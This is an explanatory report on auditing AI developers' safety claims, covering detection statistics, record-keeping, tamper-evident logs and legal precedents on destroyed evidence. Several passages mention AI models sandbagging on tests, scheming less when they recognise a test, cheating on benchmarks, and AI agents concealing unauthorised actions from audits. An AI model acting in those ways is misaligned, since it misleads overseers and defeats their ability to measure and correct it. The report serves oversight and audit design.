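Most flags will be wrong if misstatements are rare, as in the earlier example of an AI tool reading 200,000 pages. Suppose auditors check 1,000 published results, of which 2% are misstated. If they detect 80% of misstatements and wrongly flag 10% of honest results, they will flag 16 of the 20 misstated results and 98 of the 980 honest ones. Only 14% of those 114 flags will be right. The table shows the results for lower false-alarm rates.

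| False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 94% |

A flag should therefore start an inquiry, and only the result of the inquiry should count against the developer. Suppose experts investigate all 114 flags, confirm 90% of the true ones and wrongly uphold 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 14 true findings and 5 false ones, so roughly three in four findings are correct. The overall detection rate falls only from 80% to 72%, while the false alarm rate falls from 10% to 0.5%.

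A system card can contain a hundred results. With a false alarm rate of half a percent per result, and if mistakes are independent, an honest card that long has a 39% chance of receiving at least one false finding. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false alarm rate of about one in 2,000 per result. The deterrence condition depends on false accusations against whole reports, so an audit that punished developers for any single discrepancy could easily treat honest and dishonest developers much alike. It would be more sensible to reserve sanctions for large discrepancies, or for several that all favour the developer, and to let the developer respond before anything is published.

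Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers aren't suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. In the example above, auditors flagged 11.4% of results. If they know that their detection rate is 80% and their false alarm rate is 10%, they can correct for both kinds of error and estimate that (11.4 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 2%, of results are misstated, without knowing which ones. But a small error in the false alarm rate changes the estimate considerably. If they believed the rate was 9%, they would conclude that 3.4% of results were misstated, and if they believed it was 11%, only 0.6%.

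### Why some misstatements are harder to find

Detection rates will also depend on how a developer misreports. An auditor can catch an altered score by finding one log and comparing its score with the published one. If the developer instead published the best of ten runs, the auditor has to find the other nine and decide whether each was a fair attempt.

Statistics can sometimes help an auditor who has no logs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a check that uses only a model's answers to each question. It compares them with the answers of 171 other models and flags patterns that don't fit, such as getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. With a 10% false alarm rate, the check caught 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on selected questions, but only 11 of 31 in which the model underperformed evenly across the test, because the result looks much like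 that of an honest but weaker model. Picking the best of ten runs would probably also be hard to catch, because the result would look like that of a slightly better model.

An omitted test is even harder to find, because the auditor has no published number to start from. The auditor has to discover that a fourth hacking test existed, perhaps from a project plan or a computing bill. Existing records can be inadequate even for simpler questions. *BenchShield* (2026) found that they almost never established whether a model's attempt to cheat had affected its score.

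An auditor can confirm every number in a report and still not know whether its conclusion is overstated. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) observes that system cards give test results and safety conclusions but rarely explain the reasoning that connects them. In its example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer concludes that the rate in real use is below 10%. If the model recognises the tests and schemes 20 percentage points less often in them, the real rate is 25%. An auditor who reran the tests would get 5% again. The developer would be misreporting only if its own evidence had pointed to the gap, so the auditor would need to look for experiments on how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

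Intent is the hardest thing to establish. The files might show that an engineer discarded nine runs and wrote "setup broken" beside each. An auditor can check whether the run the engineer kept had the same fault. If it did, the explanation looks weak, but the engineer may still have believed it. Only evidence like a message saying "use the good one" would come close to proving intent.

This affects the penalty as well as the detection rate, because some of the heaviest penalties depend on what the developer knew. Suppose auditors find 60% of cases in which a developer published only its best run, and in a quarter of those can prove the developer knew the score was unrepresentative. A developer that does this deliberately then has a 15% chance of facing a penalty that requires such proof, even if an audit is certain.

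### What insiders add

Employees often know about the discarded runs and the reasons for them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all the reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who exposed them. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played an important part, and detection didn't rely mainly on investors, the SEC or auditors. People were significantly more likely to come forward if they had good access to information or could earn a reward, while concern for reputation had little effect except on journalists covering big cases. The study doesn't cover frauds that stayed hidden, but it suggests that auditors should expect some of their best leads to come from staff.

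Insiders should raise the detection rate most for misstatements that are hard to find from records alone. Suppose auditors working only from files would find 90% of altered scores but only 10% of omitted tests. If an employee comes forward in one case in five, and a tip raises the detection rate to 95%, the overall rate rises from 90% to 91% for altered scores and from 10% to 27% for omitted tests. Misreporting is also riskier for the developer when more people are involved. If ten people know about it and each has an independent 5% chance of speaking up, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so a whole team may stay silent.

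An audit gives employees a chance to report a misstatement to someone other than their managers. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) cite research from other industries in which staff told reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior management. They also warn that employees may censor themselves, which seems especially likely if a manager is in the room. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR asked the company whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. The question is useful, but an employee who distrusted management might have complained elsewhere, so auditors should also give staff a private way to contact them directly.

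Auditors need to check what insiders tell them. *Data-NoMAD* (2025), a paper on fraud in social science surveys, points out that someone willing to commit fraud to advance a career might make a false accusation for the same reason. Honest whistleblowers can then suffer because colleagues suspect their motives too. A tip is most useful when it identifies a particular folder, where the auditor can find records that confirm or refute it.

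### What developers believe about detection

Deterrence depends on the detection rate a developer expects for the particular misstatement it is considering, even if the true rate is different. Suppose auditors announce that they catch 60% of planted errors, but a developer works out that this means nearly all altered scores and only 10% of omitted tests. It will then omit a bad test rather than alter its score. Under the weak audit regime described earlier, which has a 5% false accusation rate, deterring an omission worth $20 million would take a sanction of about $1.1 billion. An average detection rate can therefore greatly overstate how much an audit deters a developer that chooses its method carefully.

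Developers may also try harder to hide misstatements as audits become more likely. Gans and Holden modelled this for AI agents that might take unauthorised actions, according to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In their model, more frequent audits deter some agents but give those that still break the rules a stronger incentive to conceal it. Rare random audits can deter every agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't know in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalties are large enough. If an agent can easily erase all the evidence, raising the penalty can't guarantee that anyone will catch it. The model has not been tested on developers, but they can plan ahead at least as well as AI agents can.

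Publishing audit findings changes these beliefs in conflicting ways. A well-publicised success shows other developers that auditors can catch them. But *Data-NoMAD* warns that evidence exposing one fraud contains "a recipe for thwarting detection in the future". If an audit report explains that a computing bill revealed an unreported test, the next developer may charge such a test to another project.

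Publishing auditors' failures can weaken deterrence more directly, by lowering a developer's estimate of the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer thinks auditors catch half of all misstatements, about as confidently as if it had seen them catch 5 out of 10. It then reads that auditors in a trial caught only 2 of 20 planted errors. Combining the two gives 7 out of 30, so its estimate drops to 23%. With the weak regime's other figures unchanged, the sanction needed to deter a $20 million misstatement rises from about $122 million to $299 million.

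Auditors who kept such results quiet would find it hard to hide how often audits miss misstatements. Developers' own staff would know about misstatements that had passed an audit, and they would take that knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Meanwhile, the public would go on trusting clean audits that meant very little, and nobody outside would press the auditors to improve.

Auditors might do better to copy security researchers, who often give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Auditors could improve their methods first, then publish what they had missed along with a plan to recheck old files.

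## What records should be kept, and how?

How much a later auditor can find depends largely on what the developer wrote down at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that companies often scatter the history of an AI system across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, or never capture it at all. An audit trail brings this history together so an outsider can reconstruct what staff tested, how, and with what result.

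### From plan to publication

If a developer uses four hacking tests to find out whether its new model can break into computer systems, its first record should be a plan, fixed before anyone sees a result. The plan should list all four tests, the model snapshot, the number of runs, the grading rules and the faults that would justify throwing out a run.

The plan should also define the claim the developer intends to publish. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check a claim until someone has specified its scope, the records that would settle it, who writes those records and how to decide whether the claim holds. "The model solves 61% of hacking tasks" is too vague. "Snapshot 7 solved an average of 61% of the 100 tasks, over all runs started between 1 and 5 March" is better, because a single unlisted run from those five days would contradict it.

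Similarly, leading medical journals won't publish a drug trial unless its organisers registered it publicly by the time the first patient enrolled. This makes it harder to bury an unfavourable trial or change its goal afterwards. The table lists the records that should follow the plan.

| Step | Record | Misreporting it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Tests, number of runs, grading and exclusion rules | Omitted tests; rules changed after the results |
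| Choosing the model | Exact version, safety filters, standing instructions | Testing one version and releasing another |
| Setting up | Prompts, tools, time limits, software versions | Tests the model could fail too easily |
| Running | Every run, including crashed and abandoned ones | Publishing the best of ten |
| Saving the model's work | Full transcripts | Invented scores |
| Grading | Grading program, result for each task, any regrading | Altered scores |
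| Excluding | Each dropped run or task, with who, when and why | Convenient exclusions |
| Drafting | Earlier drafts and reviewers' comments | Softened conclusions |
| Signing off | Who approved the report, and what they had seen | Managers' knowledge of a problem |
| After publication | Error reports and corrections | Known errors left in place |

If an engineer excludes nine runs with the note "setup broken", the record should identify the fault, ideally before anyone has seen the score. Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, describes software that improves an AI agent by trial and error and logs every rejected change along with the check it failed. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) reports similar logs for 1,445 automated experiments, with a complete record from proposal to decision for each one, including failures. Software already runs most AI evaluations, so it could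 also keep these records, and it would do so more reliably than people under deadline pressure.

The drug industry is again a useful model for keeping drafts. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that regulators expect every critical step in a clinical trial to leave a trail that inspectors can follow months or years later. American rules also require electronic trial records to show who changed an entry and when, without hiding the old one. With similar records of drafts, an auditor could see that a risk report went from "moderate" to "low" and ask what new evidence had come in.

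The sign-off record should include any objections and any rules that managers waived, with their reasons. It should also explain how the developer chose and paid outside testers. Staufer and colleagues found that existing evaluation reports cover this topic worst, with an average score of 0.15 out of 2.

Transcripts take up the most space, but summaries can't replace them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) interviewed four practitioners who use audit findings. Besides a list of failures, the practitioners wanted to know what the testers had covered, how they had reached each finding and whether others could reproduce it.

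### A result for every task

A total score, such as 61 out of 100, can hide several problems. If staff drop ten failed tasks as faulty, the score rises to 61 out of 90, or 68%. If a faulty grading program passes seven tasks it should have failed, the true score is 54, but an outsider who reruns the test and gets 54 will know only that the totals differ. A table with a row for each task in each run could show that all seven extra successes came from tasks with the same grading rule. The statistical check for deliberate underperformance described earlier also needs the model's answers to individual questions.

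For 100 tasks and ten runs of each, the table has only a thousand rows. Developers who worry about leaking the questions can publish just the task numbers and results.

### Why exact reruns can fail

A rerun may give a different answer even if every record was kept. A busy server processes many people's requests together, and the number of requests in the group can slightly change the order of its arithmetic. This may cause a tiny rounding difference that makes the model produce a different word, which can change the rest of its answer.

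Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran into this problem when they used a model to rank solutions to arithmetic problems. Before starting their main study, they required an agreement of 0.99 between results from identical requests made a day apart. They got 0.78 and did not go ahead with the study. Repeats on the same day were just as unstable, so the delay wasn't the cause. Four providers had similar problems. Running a model on their own server with special software helped, but only while the server wasn't busy. Their task was close to a worst case because many of the solutions were nearly tied, so a test with clear successes and failures should vary less.

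Nakajima's software avoids this problem by saving each of the model's responses. A replay reads the saved responses and makes no new requests, so it gives the same result every time. An auditor could use a replay to confirm that the transcripts add up to 61, but forged transcripts would replay the same way. The auditor therefore also needs some fresh runs, and the spread of the original ten would show how far from 61 a fresh run might fall even if the score was reported honestly.

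### Fingerprints, chains and timestamps

A developer that keeps its own records could edit them before the auditor arrives. A *hash function* makes such edits visible. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The developer makes a *hash commitment* by depositing the fingerprint with an outsider on the day of the test. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), any commitment must be *hiding*, so the outsider learns nothing about the file, and *binding*, so the developer can't later produce a different file that matches the fingerprint.

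In a chained log, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. The table shows a toy version, which starts from 200. The rule is to multiply the previous fingerprint by 37, add the new score and keep the last three digits.

| Run | Score | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 200 × 37 + 61 = 7,461 | 461 |
| 2 | 58 | 461 × 37 + 58 = 17,115 | 115 |
| 3 | 64 | 115 × 37 + 64 = 4,319 | 319 |

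The developer deposits the third fingerprint, 319. If someone later changes the second score from 58 to 63, the second fingerprint becomes 120 and the third becomes 504, which doesn't match the deposit.

This toy rule is easy to beat, since scores of 61, 59 and 27 also end in 319. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce fingerprints 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. But there are only 101 possible scores, so an outsider could hash each one and see which matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

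The outsider can be a timestamping service, which signs the fingerprint together with the date and time. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, stamps batches of records this way. If the stamp comes from an officially approved service, EU law presumes the records are intact.

A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, so a developer could run the hacking test on Monday and stamp its "plan" on Tuesday. It could also deposit ten different plans and later open the one that suits it best. To discourage this, the outsider should publish how many deposits each developer has made.

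Hash-chained logging is fast enough to be practical. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) found that it took tens of microseconds per event, so logging a million events would add less than two minutes. It also exposed every alteration in 2,000 trials.

### Runs that nobody recorded

Now suppose the developer does the same three runs but logs only the first and the third. The fingerprints are 461 and 121, and the developer deposits 121. Three years later, an auditor repeats the calculation, gets 121 and finds no discrepancy.

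Zhao proves that signing or chaining log entries cannot solve this, because the logs are identical whether or not the hidden run took place, and no method that reads only those logs can tell the two histories apart. *Mandato* describes its log as letting an auditor verify completeness without trusting the operator, but that can apply only to events that reached the log. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant with a hash-chained lab notebook, offers a more modest guarantee. A mismatched fingerprint proves that something has changed, but a match proves only that nothing has changed since the software made the record.

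Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. The software that passes messages between a model and its test environment is called a *harness*, and it usually writes the only record of what happened. *Hearsay* (Zhao, 2026) examined 16 harnesses. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote. In one unmodified run of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, the record contained only the last two of four messages, while a second ledger kept outside the harness contained all four. The paper reports that when 28 omissions and fabrications were planted, a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none and the outside ledger caught all 28.

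A developer therefore needs a second record that its evaluation team doesn't write. Zhao gives the example of an AI agent whose log lists three emails when the company's mail gateway delivered four. For evaluations, the server that runs the model could keep the second record by issuing a number before each run starts. Ten runs would then use ten numbers, even if nine crashed or gave disappointing results, and if a system card relied on run 7, an auditor would know to ask about the other nine. Zhu and Zhang used a counter like this, which reserved a place before each request went out and included retries.

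Computing use provides another check on the log. Suppose one run of the hacking test takes 400 chip-hours, and usage records for the testing machines show 4,000. The log should then contain about ten runs. This check works badly when applied to a whole company's computing use. If a large developer uses 10 million chip-hours a week and its accounts are accurate to 1%, the margin of error is 100,000 chip-hours, while nine hidden runs would use only 3,600. Counting the requests sent to one model snapshot would be far more sensitive.

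A determined company could still copy the model to machines outside the system and test it there. But it would need help from the staff who run the machines as well as those who run the tests, and any of them might reveal it.

### Sealed records and surprise checks

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) combines sealed records with random checks. It is designed for customers who pay a provider to *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. A dishonest provider could save money by skipping some of the training.

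The provider makes a fingerprinted record of every training step and saves the complete training state at regular intervals, which were every five steps in the main experiments. When training ends, it seals the whole chain of records. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after that, so the provider can't prepare those steps specially. For each one, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results bit by bit. About 80% of the checks go to the 15% of steps whose reported figures look most unusual, and the rest can go to any step.

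In one test, Xia and colleagues planted three violations in a 100-step training run on a model with 7 billion parameters. The auditor drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed, but the eighth failed because the provider had reported an update of size zero when the true size was 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations caught both. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

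Focusing checks on unusual steps saved time only when violations looked unusual. Xia and colleagues first calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of selecting a bad step. When the provider had secretly quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the audit took 49% less time than one with purely random checks if there were five bad steps, and 67% less if there were ten. When the provider had skipped updates, which didn't stand out, the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks.

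These savings may not carry over to real audits. The calculation relied on knowing where the violations were, which an auditor wouldn't know, and the timings come from a single honest training run. A provider could also smooth the figures it reports so that bad steps look ordinary. Exact replay also needs matching hardware, and it made training 13% to 50% slower on the 7-billion-parameter model.

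Xia and colleagues calculated the penalties needed for deterrence, assuming that a provider that is caught also loses its gain, but they didn't measure deterrence itself. Ten random checks on a 200-step run catch a single bad step 5% of the time, so the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. If there are ten bad steps, the chance of catching at least one rises to 41%, and a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough.

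Test runs are independent, so a developer can leave one out without affecting the others, whereas removing a training step would disturb the next step, which builds on it. Sealed records with random checks should therefore work much better against altered results than against hidden runs. Suppose a developer raises a score from 61 to 75 by marking 14 failures as successes, and then seals the file. An auditor who reads the transcripts of ten of the 100 tasks, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of reading at least one of the 14.

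### Keeping the model itself

An auditor who wants to rerun a 2026 test in 2029 needs the model that was tested. Drug regulators faced a similar problem in the late 1980s, when they found that some American makers of generic drugs had submitted the brand-name product for testing in place of their own. The Food and Drug Administration now requires the laboratory that compares the two drugs to keep samples of both for at least five years after approval, rather than return them to the manufacturer. A developer that tests one version of a model and releases another is making the same kind of switch.

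Storing a model costs far less than training it. At $20 per terabyte a month, a two-terabyte snapshot costs $480 a year and 50 snapshots cost $24,000. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An auditor would also want the snapshots that staff tested but never released, along with the filters, tools and grading programs.

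Outsiders can't normally see whether a developer has kept such a promise, but a technique called *proof of retrievability* would let them check. The developer registers a fingerprint when it archives the file. Every few months, a verifier picks some small blocks of the file at random, and the developer sends back a short proof that it still has them, which the verifier can check without seeing the weights. If 1% of the blocks had gone missing, 460 random picks would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

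These proofs show only that the developer still has the file it registered, which might be a file full of zeros. Someone has to load the file at the start and confirm that it behaves like the released model.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to keep checking the link while the model is on sale. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model at launch and commits to a record of the calculations behind each answer. Auditors send questions as ordinary customers, then identify themselves after receiving an answer and demand proof that the fingerprinted model produced it. The record takes about a kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word), so a test that generated 100 million tokens would need about 100 gigabytes.

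### Tests in secure hardware

Developers worry that outside testers will leak their models, and testers worry that developers will see the questions and train on them. Some processors have a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that can run a test without showing either side the other's secrets. The hardware also signs a statement of exactly which software it ran.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this to AI that scores grant applications. An outsider can check that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the hardware loaded the approved model and scoring rules, and that nobody has altered the application or the result. A timestamp shows that the result predates any dispute about it.

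A similar system for AI evaluations could establish which model ran and what it scored. The developer could still test setups elsewhere and bring in only the one that scored best, so auditors would also need numbered runs and a record of tests outside the protected area. The technology is at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but as of January 2026 it had involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

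### Who keeps the records, and who may open them

The team that wrote a report shouldn't have sole control of the evidence for it. International guidelines for drug trials likewise say that the company sponsoring a trial should not have exclusive control of the data that doctors collect. American stockbrokers may keep their own electronic records, but only in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system that logs every change and can restore the original. A senior officer or an outside firm must also promise in writing to give regulators the records if the broker doesn't.

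AI developers could divide their records by how dangerous a leak would be. Fingerprints and run numbers are tiny and reveal little, so an outsider can hold them. An outsider could also store encrypted copies of the text logs while someone else, such as a regulator, kept the key. The weights should probably stay with the developer, because a second copy would give thieves a second target. Keeping the text logs for ten years, as the European code of practice requires for evaluation descriptions, would give auditors' tools plenty of time to improve.

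Some transcripts contain personal data, for example if a test uses real customers' conversations. *Mandato* keeps only fingerprints of sensitive details in its main log. A developer that did this could delete the details later without breaking the chain, although an auditor could then no longer read them. Transcripts of biological-weapons tests may contain instructions that nobody should circulate. A few vetted specialists could read those transcripts on the developer's premises.

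To protect trade secrets, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers tiers of access, time limits and *clean rooms*, which are controlled environments where auditors can work with sensitive files without taking them away. Brundage and colleagues mention giving different auditors different parts of the evidence. This limits the damage from a leak but can weaken the audit. If one auditor sees only the run logs and another sees only the computing bills, neither may notice that the logs and bills don't match.

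### How deep should an audit go?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model, and a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
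| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year |

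An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word, and so would probably never hear about nine discarded runs. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests and base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they could easily miss a fourth hacking test with no log.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Large developers could easily afford a $1 million audit.

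It would make sense for developers to keep records good enough for AAL-3 now, even if they expect only AAL-1 audits for the next few years, because they can't log a run after it has finished.

### Audit teams inside the company

Someone also has to check in the meantime that staff are keeping these records. Gomez and colleagues suggest an internal audit team, which most large listed companies already have. The team reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. A developer can employ the team itself, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining them, with an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists and decide how much each of them sees.

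By one estimate, major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a team that audited once a year would arrive after about three releases. Findings about a model also go out of date faster than findings about how a company makes decisions, so the team could check the run records at every release and review the sign-off rules once a year.

An internal audit team could also issue the run numbers and keep the second ledger. In Zhao's proof, a record counts as independent if the team under audit can't control whoever writes it, and another department can meet that condition. This would be a good safeguard against an evaluation team that wanted to hide a bad run from its managers. It would offer less protection if the chief executive wanted to hide the run, because both teams work for the chief executive. The internal team should therefore send its fingerprints and run numbers to an outsider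 every day, before anyone knows which results the company will want to publish.

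## What happens when records are missing or were never made?

An outsider who holds fingerprints and run numbers can use them to prove that a developer has lost or deleted a file, but not to show what was in it. A developer may therefore prefer to delete a damaging file if the penalty for a missing file is lower than the penalty for what the file would have proved.

### When destroying a record pays

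Suppose a developer has misstated a result and an auditor is coming. If it keeps the records, it can expect to lose d · S, the detection rate times the sanction. If it destroys them, the auditor can no longer prove the misstatement but notices the gap with probability m, and the developer pays a penalty M for the missing records. Destroying the records pays whenever

**m · M < d · S.**

If d is 0.4 and S is $150 million, a developer that keeps the records pays $60 million on average. If m is 0.9 and M is $1 million, about the size of one state fine, a developer that destroys them pays $0.9 million on average. M would have to be at least $67 million to remove the financial incentive to destroy the records.

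Raising S, the fine for misreporting, gives the developer a stronger incentive to destroy its records. If S doubles, keeping the records costs $120 million on average, while destroying them still costs $0.9 million. The developer can work this out before publishing, so a misstatement worth $20 million looks profitable however large S is.

Destroying files rarely removes all the evidence. If backups, computing bills and former employees still gave the auditor a 10% chance of proving the misstatement, the developer's expected loss after destroying the files would be $15.9 million, still far below $60 million.

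Never making a record is even safer for a developer than deleting one, because there is no deletion to notice. If the developer runs a test with logging switched off, m might be only 5%, and M would have to reach $1.2 billion. Issuing a number before each run helps mainly by raising m.

### Assuming the worst

An auditor who finds a file missing could presume that it contained whatever the developer least wanted anyone to see. Lawyers call this an *adverse inference*. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why it can be powerful.

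Suppose each developer has a file that would earn it a score for honest reporting, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Developers can open their files or withhold them but can't alter them. If auditors give every withheld file the average score of 50, all the developers above 50 will open theirs. The files still withheld now average 25, so developers between 25 and 50 open theirs too. This continues until only the developers with the lowest scores withhold their files, and auditors are right to treat withholding as evidence of dishonest reporting.

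The argument assumes that every developer has a file to open. Suppose instead that one in ten has lost its file innocently and can't prove it. These developers raise the silent group's average score, and the process stops at a score of 24. At that point the innocent developers average 50, those hiding something average 12, and the whole silent group averages 24, so no developer below 24 gains by opening its file. Almost a quarter of developers can then hide among the innocent ones, who get a score of 24 when they deserve 50 on average. Cutting innocent losses to 1% lowers the cut-off only to 9.

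Records can be lost without any intent to hide something. The faulty setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors also switched off the logs for eleven months, and it would be unreasonable to presume that all 133 million affected chats were about weapons.

The presumption also fails when nobody knows which records should exist. An auditor can't assume the worst about a hacking test that no plan mentions. And since California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep run logs, a developer that has none can reply that it never promised to keep them. The auditor needs a list of required records written before the test.

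### What underlying records add

A study of medical trials suggests how much reviewers miss without the underlying records. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) checked 526 trials submitted to a journal he helped edit, looking for false data such as copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations. For 153 trials he had a spreadsheet with every patient's measurements, and he found false data in 67 (44%). For the other 373 he had only the manuscript and supporting documents, and he found false data in 6 (2%). He judged 40 trials in the first group and 3 in the second to be fatally flawed.

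A typical paper gives about ten summary figures on the patients' condition before treatment, whereas the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. In one trial the journal had already published, Carlisle found copied blocks of data only when he sorted the spreadsheet's rows by age, height and weight. A statistical check on the published averages would not have flagged 61 of the 73 trials with false data. Asking for records only when a report looks suspicious would therefore miss most of the problems.

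The gap between 44% and 2% overstates what the spreadsheets contributed, because Carlisle didn't choose the trials at random. Until March 2019, he asked for spreadsheets only when he was already suspicious of a trial. After that, the journal routinely asked for them from seven countries that submitted many papers. His breakdown by country allows a fairer comparison. Among trials from those seven countries, the share in which he found false data rose from about 7% before the change to about 40% after it.

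Even that comparison depends on one person's judgment. Carlisle knew where each trial came from, and he acknowledges that his growing suspicion of some countries may have magnified any bias. But he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look, so the true share could be higher. False data also isn't always fraud. The journal published two of the trials after helping their authors correct what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors.

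If missing logs reduced an AI auditor's detection rate by the same factor, from 40% to just under 7%, the sanction needed to deter a $20 million misstatement would rise from $157 million to about $3.3 billion under the weak audit regime described earlier. The increase is much more than sixfold because deterrence depends on the gap between the detection rate and the 5% false accusation rate, and that gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to less than 2.

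Carlisle's figures show no sign that the routine requests discouraged false data. After adjusting for whether he had a spreadsheet, trials submitted after March 2019 had about the same odds of containing false data as earlier ones. The estimate is so uncertain that the odds could have more than halved or more than doubled, and many authors may not have known about the new policy. At least 24 of the trials with false data were eventually published, all but three in other journals. A developer in Illinois could similarly switch to an auditor that asks for fewer records.

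### Shredded papers and deleted chats

The collapse of Arthur Andersen, which economists used to estimate how many frauds go undetected, began with destroyed records. In October 2001, as the SEC began asking about Enron, one of Andersen's lawyers reminded the Enron team of the firm's policy on discarding documents. Staff then shredded paper and deleted emails for more than two weeks, stopping only after the SEC sent a subpoena. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions hadn't properly required proof that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong, but by then the firm had practically ceased to exist.

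Andersen was fined only $500,000. The loss of its clients destroyed the firm, although many of them would have left anyway because it failed to stop Enron's fraud.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started, can now go to prison for up to 20 years. The act also led to a rule that auditors of listed companies keep their working papers for seven years. Prison is a serious threat even to a manager who expects to have changed jobs before an audit. But the auditors in Illinois will be private firms working under state law, so deleting a run log to mislead one of them wouldn't necessarily obstruct a federal investigation. The crime also doesn't cover failing to make a log in the first place.

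In a more recent case, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in 2020 over its control of Android apps. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting, and Google let employees who were under orders to preserve evidence decide which chats to keep. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes Google's defence that it had taken reasonable steps, that the rules don't demand perfection, and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the lost chats harmed their case.

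Judge James Donato disagreed. He called the failure intentional and considered an adverse inference "a reasonable and proportionate remedy", according to Edelman in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. The instruction was permissive, so jurors could assume the lost chats would have hurt Google but didn't have to. They found for Epic on every count in less than four hours, Legal Dive reported. They also had a month of other evidence, so nobody can tell how much the missing chats mattered. Judges in two later antitrust cases against Google criticised the deletions but imposed no sanction for them, having found against the company on other evidence.

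In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Companies can delete a lot before then, as a dispute over OpenAI's training data shows. In mid-2022, OpenAI deleted two datasets that it had made from pirated books and used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. After copyright holders sued, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. OpenAI later withdrew that explanation and argued that its reasons were covered by *attorney-client privilege*, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court.

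Stein (2026), a federal judge, ruled in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* that OpenAI could keep its lawyers' communications about the deletion of the datasets private. OpenAI recovered versions of the datasets, though the plaintiffs say these are incomplete. An AI auditor could easily meet the same obstacle, although the case does not concern evaluations. A law that set a fixed period for keeping evaluation records, whether or not anyone expected a lawsuit, would leave less room for such arguments.

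### Research that lawyers steer

Meta is accused of preventing awkward evidence from being created. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave Congress internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers' mental health. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta as a researcher for six years, testified that the company then gave its lawyers control over sensitive research (Sattizahn, 2025, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*). He alleged that Meta dropped survey questions about psychological harm because the answers were too "risky" to know, softened reports, destroyed recordings and notes, and had contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim ignorance.

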